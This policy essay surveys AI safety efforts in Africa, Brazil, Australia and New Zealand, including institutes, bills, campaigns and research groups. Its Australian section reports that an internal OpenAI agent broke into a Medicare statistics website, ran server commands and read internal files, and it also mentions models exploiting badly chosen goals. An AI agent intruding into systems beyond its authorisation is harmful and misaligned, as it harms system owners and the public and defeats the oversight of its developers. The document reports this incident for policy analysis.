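Ireri and colleagues examine which risks evaluators should test for in countries that don't build frontier models. OpenAI's safety framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Ireri and colleagues keep the threshold for deaths and injuries but replace the dollar figure with a loss of 5% of a country's annual output.

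They note that a $200 billion disaster would equal about 6% of Britain's annual output but about 150% of Kenya's, so a single dollar threshold could miss a disaster that ruins a smaller economy. Under their definition, a loss of $6.5 billion would be severe in Kenya, and about $41 million would be enough in São Tomé and Príncipe.

The case is strong against the companies' thresholds but weaker against recent laws. California already counts more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident as catastrophic, which is a lower threshold than 5% of Kenya's annual output. The new definition's 5% threshold would be stricter than California's only in countries with annual output below $20 billion, such as Rwanda and Malawi.

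To find such risks, evaluators would look at the danger, the weaknesses that let it do harm, and the people exposed to it. For example, only about 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity, so a safeguard that depends on a doctor checking an AI's advice online could fail during a power cut. The system should be safe without that check. Ireri and colleagues don't test any model, and their method would be more convincing if someone used it to find a failure that an ordinary evaluation had missed.

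They also found no distinctly African way for a model to become misaligned. A model that exploits a badly chosen goal would do so in Lagos as well as in London, but unfamiliar languages and conditions may expose the problem sooner. African evaluators can therefore help developers elsewhere find such problems earlier.

### Brazil's AI bill and a proposed institute

Brazil's main AI bill, PL 2338, goes further on advanced AI than others in Latin America. It includes rules for general-purpose models, mentions systemic risk, requires reports of serious incidents and bans autonomous weapons. But the Brazilian survey of the region found that the bill has no computing threshold, no provision on loss of control and no safety institute. When the survey came out, the lower house was expected to vote on the bill soon. CEGIA, a Brazilian AI governance center, works on the bill, according to Apart Research's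 *HackTalk*, though it is unclear how much of the text the center has influenced.

Two Rio de Janeiro think tanks, CEBRI and ITS Rio, have proposed an AI safety institute for Brazil. CEBRI's *An AI Safety and Opportunities Institute for Brazil* describes it as a technical adviser with independent governance and no regulatory role. The institute would look for useful applications of AI as well as risks, which suits a country that mostly uses models built abroad.

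The best argument for the institute is the bill's rule on incidents, because someone has to understand a company's technical report and decide whether the explanation is plausible. An ordinary regulator may not have the staff to do this. Advocates could therefore ask for a small team to analyze incident reports, which would be easier to fund than a full institute. The proposal currently has no budget or legal mandate.

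### The dispute over imported priorities

Ireri and colleagues limit their definition to sudden harms that wouldn't have happened without frontier AI. Orembo is more concerned about slow harms, such as credit scores that shut informal workers out of loans, or welfare software that offers no appeal. Medical translation tools can also be dangerous: a UN scientific panel described machines that translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides". A model could cause all of these harms even if it passed every frontier safety test.

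The work behind AI models also causes harm. In 2021 and 2022, workers in Nairobi earned less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could build a filter for such text. To them, a safety movement that worried about future superintelligence but ignored their pay would look like something brought in from abroad. Chinasa Okolo, a computer scientist who spoke at the African Hub's launch, said Western approaches to AI safety often leave out the experience of the Global South, according to UCT News' *UCT launches African hub to lead AI safety and governance debates* (2025).

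Other regional authors think these countries shouldn't ignore frontier risks. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, by Abungu and several colleagues, argues that weak health systems and small reserves would make a disaster harder to survive, even if it began with a model from California. The Brazilian survey adds that models' safeguards often work less well in Portuguese, Spanish and Indigenous languages, which could make models easier to misuse in Latin America. It also compares the gradual disempowerment described by the Prague researchers to the region's old worry about dependence on foreign technology and capital.

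The two camps overlap. Okolo coauthored the study by Ireri and colleagues, and Orembo calls the concerns about frontier models legitimate. The camps disagree mainly about what should come first.

The criticism that frontier risk displaces other work is weak when it's about money. Coefficient Giving's roughly $800,000 in Latin America came from a budget for catastrophic risks, so it probably wouldn't have gone to labor rights instead. The criticism is stronger when it's about officials' time. If a ministry has three people who understand AI and they spend a month on a frontier risk plan, they can't spend that month on welfare software.

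What a government can change also matters. Kenya can set rules for data-labeling companies in Nairobi, but it can't make an American company delay a model. Its lawmakers therefore have good reason to start with present harms, while researchers study frontier models and prepare advice for international talks. A commenter from Chile on the Brazilian survey argued that most of the best opportunities to reduce AI risk are in the United States, China, Britain or the EU. That may be right for young researchers who are free to move, but it is of little use to officials in Santiago.

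A safety group in Nairobi could also hire former data labelers to judge models' answers in Swahili. They have experience recognizing harmful text, and the AI judges in the international network's tests were unreliable in that language. The group's first budget should include proper pay and psychological support for them.

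## Campaigning for a national institute in Australia and New Zealand

Australia belonged to the international network of AI safety institutes for a year before it decided to found its own institute. The government funded it in November 2025, after more than two years of campaigning. Seven months later, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. By the end of 2026, the government was promising much stricter rules than it had wanted when it founded the institute.

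### A long way from the companies

Safety researchers in Australia and New Zealand already work in English, and both countries have strong universities and close ties to the United States and Britain. Neither country has a developer of frontier models, but their main handicap is distance. A flight from Sydney takes about 14 hours to San Francisco and nearly a day to London. In December, 9 a.m. in Sydney is 2 p.m. the previous day in San Francisco and 10 p.m. the previous day in London, so remote work with California is practical about four days a week, but remote work with London is tiring.

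Good researchers face few barriers to leaving. Australians, for example, have their own American work visa, the E-3, which has no lottery. Jan Leike and Tom Everitt both did their doctorates at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra. Leike later led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco, and Everitt joined Google DeepMind in London. A national institute could give such people a reason to stay or return.

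### The campaign

Good Ancestors, a charity that works on policy for catastrophic risks, coordinates Australians for AI Safety, a loose coalition of researchers and other supporters. In a July 2023 open letter to the science minister, the coalition asked the government to accept that AI could have catastrophic consequences, work with other countries on the problem, and support safety research.

Campaigners then made more specific requests to parliament, including in inquiries that were not about AI. *Cyber Security Legislative Package*, a submission on a set of 2024 bills, proposed an institute to evaluate AI models and warn policymakers about coming risks. It also proposed that the bills' explanatory notes mention "AI crises" alongside terrorist attacks, floods and bushfires. In November 2024, a Senate committee on AI recommended a dedicated law for high-risk uses. The Australian Government's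 *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* did not appear until April 2026, and it still favored adapting existing laws.

The campaigners could also point to public opinion. In early 2024, researchers at the University of Queensland and the research group Ready Research surveyed 1,141 Australians online. About 80% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and about 90% supported a new regulatory body for AI. The sampling error is only two or three percentage points. The wording is a bigger problem, because people tend to agree with statements put to them and can call something a priority without weighing it against other goals. Another question provides better evidence because it required respondents to compare goals. When the researchers asked what the government should concentrate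 on in its AI policy, respondents put preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes first.

Before the May 2025 election, Australians for AI Safety published another open letter demanding an AI safety institute and an AI act with binding rules for developers and users. The group argued that Australia had promised an institute at the Seoul summit a year earlier. The Seoul text was looser, since it also mentioned research programs and other institutions, but ministers would have found it awkward to say so while other signatories were opening institutes.

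### Why the government agreed

The Australian government announced the institute on 25 November 2025. A week later, it published the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025) and dropped the mandatory rules for high-risk AI that it had proposed the year before. The campaign had asked for both the institute and mandatory rules, and the government met only the first demand, which was easier to meet.

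Internal briefings, released in 2026 under freedom of information law, give some idea of the reasons. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026) says the announcement would reaffirm Australia's commitments from the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits. It also mentions the international network's meeting in San Diego, which began nine days after the announcement. The legible parts mention outside groups mainly as people to inform. This is weak evidence against the campaign's influence, because officials blacked out much of the text and seldom credit lobbyists.

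Australia's international commitments explain why it chose an institute better than they explain the timing, since it went 18 months after the Seoul summit without one. The campaign may have kept the promise from being forgotten. But the timing also suited the government, which was about to abandon its mandatory rules and needed to show it was acting on safety. The briefing calls the institute a key element of Australia's approach to regulation.

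### The institute in 2026

The institute received A$29.8 million over four years (about US$19 million at the time), an average of A$7.45 million a year. News reports gave the total as A$29.9 million. According to Failure First, Good Ancestors surveyed 139 AI safety professionals in January 2026, and 77% recommended an operating budget of at least A$25 million a year. Some respondents may have favoured a larger budget because they hoped to work there, but the budget is small regardless. If each employee cost A$200,000 a year, A$7.45 million would pay for 37 people, with no money for computing.

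The institute is a branch of the industry department, with teams for emerging risks, technical evaluation, advice to agencies, and relations with regulators. It has no statutory powers and doesn't enforce anything, though when the government announced it, Information Age's *Australia to establish AI safety institute* reported that it would ensure companies complied with Australian law. The minister, Ayres (2025), said it would publish research for the Australian people, but by February the department planned to pass most of the institute's findings to businesses and the public through another body, the National AI Centre.

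Daily Nous' *Philosopher to Head Australian Government's AI Safety Institute* reports that the government chose Kate Conroy, a philosopher who would keep her job working on responsible AI for the air force. The department also advertised for a head of research and testing, research scientists and engineers. Good Ancestors sensibly followed up the successful campaign by offering applicants advice on partners' visas, security clearance and moving back to Australia.

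The department expected Australia's AI Safety Institute to be able to test frontier models itself by 30 April 2026. On its website, the institute describes joint tests with other countries, agreements with AI companies and sponsorship of the Australian AI Safety Forum, but it names no frontier model that it has tested on its own. Since the minister promised technical assessments and transparency, campaigners could reasonably ask it to publish one evaluation a year.

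### The Medicare breach

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get unpublished data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics website for Medicare, the public health insurance system. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or other personal information. But the agent had run commands on the server, read parts of internal files and created a small test file.

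Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages tabled in parliament:

| Step | Dates | Time | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security team records the breach | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | Monitoring agents while they run |
| OpenAI tells Services Australia, the agency that runs the website | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | A legal deadline for reporting |
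| The prime minister's office and the safety institute find out | 10 to 19 September | 9 days | A known contact who is always on duty |

A reporting deadline, which politicians took up first, would have dealt with only about a third of the delay. Most of the delay came before OpenAI had noticed anything, so a law would also have to require companies to monitor their agents during internal testing.

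Distance played a small part in the delay. OpenAI's email arrived at 2:42 a.m. in Canberra, mid-morning in San Francisco. It went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and nobody read it for almost 36 hours. The safety institute had agreements with AI companies but was among the last to hear, so any group advising a government on such an agreement should check that the agreement includes an emergency contact.

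Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the Medicare breach public in late September and raised it in a speech at the UN, as Hollingworth reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026). Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The breach was easier to explain to voters than a warning about future systems, because nearly everyone in Australia uses Medicare.

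### From an adviser to a regulator

On 10 November, the Australian government announced an AI safety regulator. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the regulator could penalize companies that break mandatory safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly. The safety institute would carry out the checks. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* adds that developers would have to assess risks and regularly disclose how they manage them.

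The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review led by the prime minister's department (PM&C). One was to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm. This could fill a gap in the law, as ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law.

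None of this is law yet, and the government plans to legislate in 2027. In July, before anyone in Canberra knew about the breach, the government had already announced an Office of AI and national AI standards. *New Australian Standards for AI promise creative protections and datacentre rules* (Gupta, 2026) describes a plan focused on artists and data centers. The breach probably moved frontier safety to the center of that plan. It also revived the campaign's second demand, binding rules, within a year of the government rejecting it. As in Germany, an outside event determined the timing, and the advocates benefited from having already asked for something specific.

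Enforcement will be difficult because Australia has fewer than 30 million people, and a company could release its models there late or not at all. However, Australia has some experience regulating American technology companies. It has had an online safety commissioner since 2015 and has banned children under 16 from major social media platforms. AI companies also want to build data centers there, and The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that the breach had increased scrutiny of approvals for these centers.

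PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* also recommends reducing the distance to frontier AI companies by exchanging staff with them and encouraging them to do research and safety work in Australia, so that the government has more leverage over them. This could let local researchers find jobs and get access to models without leaving the country. But it could also give the companies leverage over the government. A government that has courted a company may hesitate to fine it, as France's support for Mistral suggests, and an evaluator on secondment may not want to offend a future employer. A rule that returning staff can't assess their former hosts for a year or two would help.

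The safety institute's budget was set for an advisory body with no enforcement role. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the staff to test models and investigate incidents would come from. Campaigners have a good case for making the institute's funding their next demand, because the new law would depend on its tests.

Local groups could also prepare politicians better. After OpenAI's Jason Kwon appeared before parliament's joint committee on AI, Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, complained in *The Guardian* in October that the committee's questions had been too easy. The deputy chair later demanded to know why Walsh hadn't supplied harder ones (Brookes, *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing*, 2026), which suggests that the committee might welcome outside help. Local groups could send every committee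 member five questions a few days before the next company appears.

### Research in Melbourne, Sydney and Canberra

Melbourne is known for research on how neural networks change during training. In 2024, Jesse Hoogland, Daniel Murfet and colleagues, some of them at the University of Melbourne, studied this using the local learning coefficient, λ, which describes how much a model's parameters can change before its error rises noticeably. For small ε, the volume of nearby parameter settings whose error is within ε of the minimum is roughly proportional to ε^λ.

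In a toy model with two parameters and error w₁² + w₂², both parameters matter and λ is 1, so making ε 100 times smaller makes the volume 100 times smaller. If the error is just w₁², the second parameter has no effect and λ is ½, so the same change in ε makes the volume only 10 times smaller. A low λ means the model is effectively simpler than its number of parameters suggests.

The researchers estimated λ repeatedly while they trained a small language model. Its rises and falls divided the training into stages, most of which matched a change in what the model could do. For example, the model first learned which words often follow each other, and later learned to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. Someone watching only the model's error would have missed some of these changes. A similar measure might warn developers when a large model is acquiring a dangerous ability,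 but this is unproven, because the model in this study had only about three million parameters and the researchers already knew which abilities to look for.

In Sydney, the Gradient Institute studies how groups of AI agents fail. It argued in a 2025 report that a collection of safe agents isn't necessarily a safe system. For instance, several copies of one model may all make the same mistake, or agents may accept one another's errors instead of correcting them. The national safety institute lists multi-agent systems among its research interests, so this is a natural subject for a partnership. Lyptus Research, the new group that a Berkeley regrantor funded, is also in Sydney.

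Canberra is strongest in theory. Marcus Hutter, who supervised Leike and Everitt at ANU, devised AIXI, the ideal agent that the Tokyo researchers analyzed. ANU's researchers should also find it easier to advise the institute because they are in the capital, if they are willing to write for officials as well as for journals.

Australian groups already have some standing abroad. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* names the Gradient Institute, Good Ancestors and the company Harmony Intelligence among its contributors. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* proposes that Australia could take on a new role, checking whether countries keep to agreements on AI. TARA, the technical course that now has a Tokyo branch, began in Australia as a part-time program with Saturday meetings, so participants don't have to leave their jobs or fly to London.

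### New Zealand

New Zealand's safety community is much smaller. It has held its first national conference, but the country has no safety institute and isn't in the international network. New Zealand also loses people to the hubs and to Australia, where New Zealanders can live and work without applying for a visa in advance. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in London, grew up and studied in New Zealand.

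New Zealand's National-led government, which took office in 2023, wanted light regulation. Its AI strategy of July 2025 aimed to get businesses to use AI more, and relied on existing laws, such as those on privacy and consumer protection, instead of a new AI act. The government reasoned that the country mostly uses models built elsewhere and that uncertainty about new rules would discourage businesses. The Medicare breach weakens this argument, because Australia mostly uses foreign models too, and nobody there had chosen to use the agent that broke into the Medicare website.

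*How to Act Now to Prepare for Frontier AI*, from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, tells organizations to fix software flaws quickly, replace or isolate old systems, and prepare for incidents. These steps would make a break-in less likely, but they wouldn't make a foreign company report one.

In 2025, more than 20 academics and other experts, including Andrew Lensen of Victoria University of Wellington, wrote to the leaders of New Zealand's two main parties to ask for cross-party work on regulating AI. Asking both parties was wise because New Zealand holds elections every three years, and a new government could easily drop its predecessor's plan.

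New Zealand has just over five million people and would find a full institute hard to staff, so a safety group in Wellington could start by asking for a share in Australia's institute. New Zealand could second two or three evaluators to Canberra and ask companies to report incidents to both governments at once. The two countries already set many food standards through a joint agency, but they spent more than a decade planning a joint medicines regulator before giving up in 2014, so a staff exchange that needs no new treaty is the better first request.
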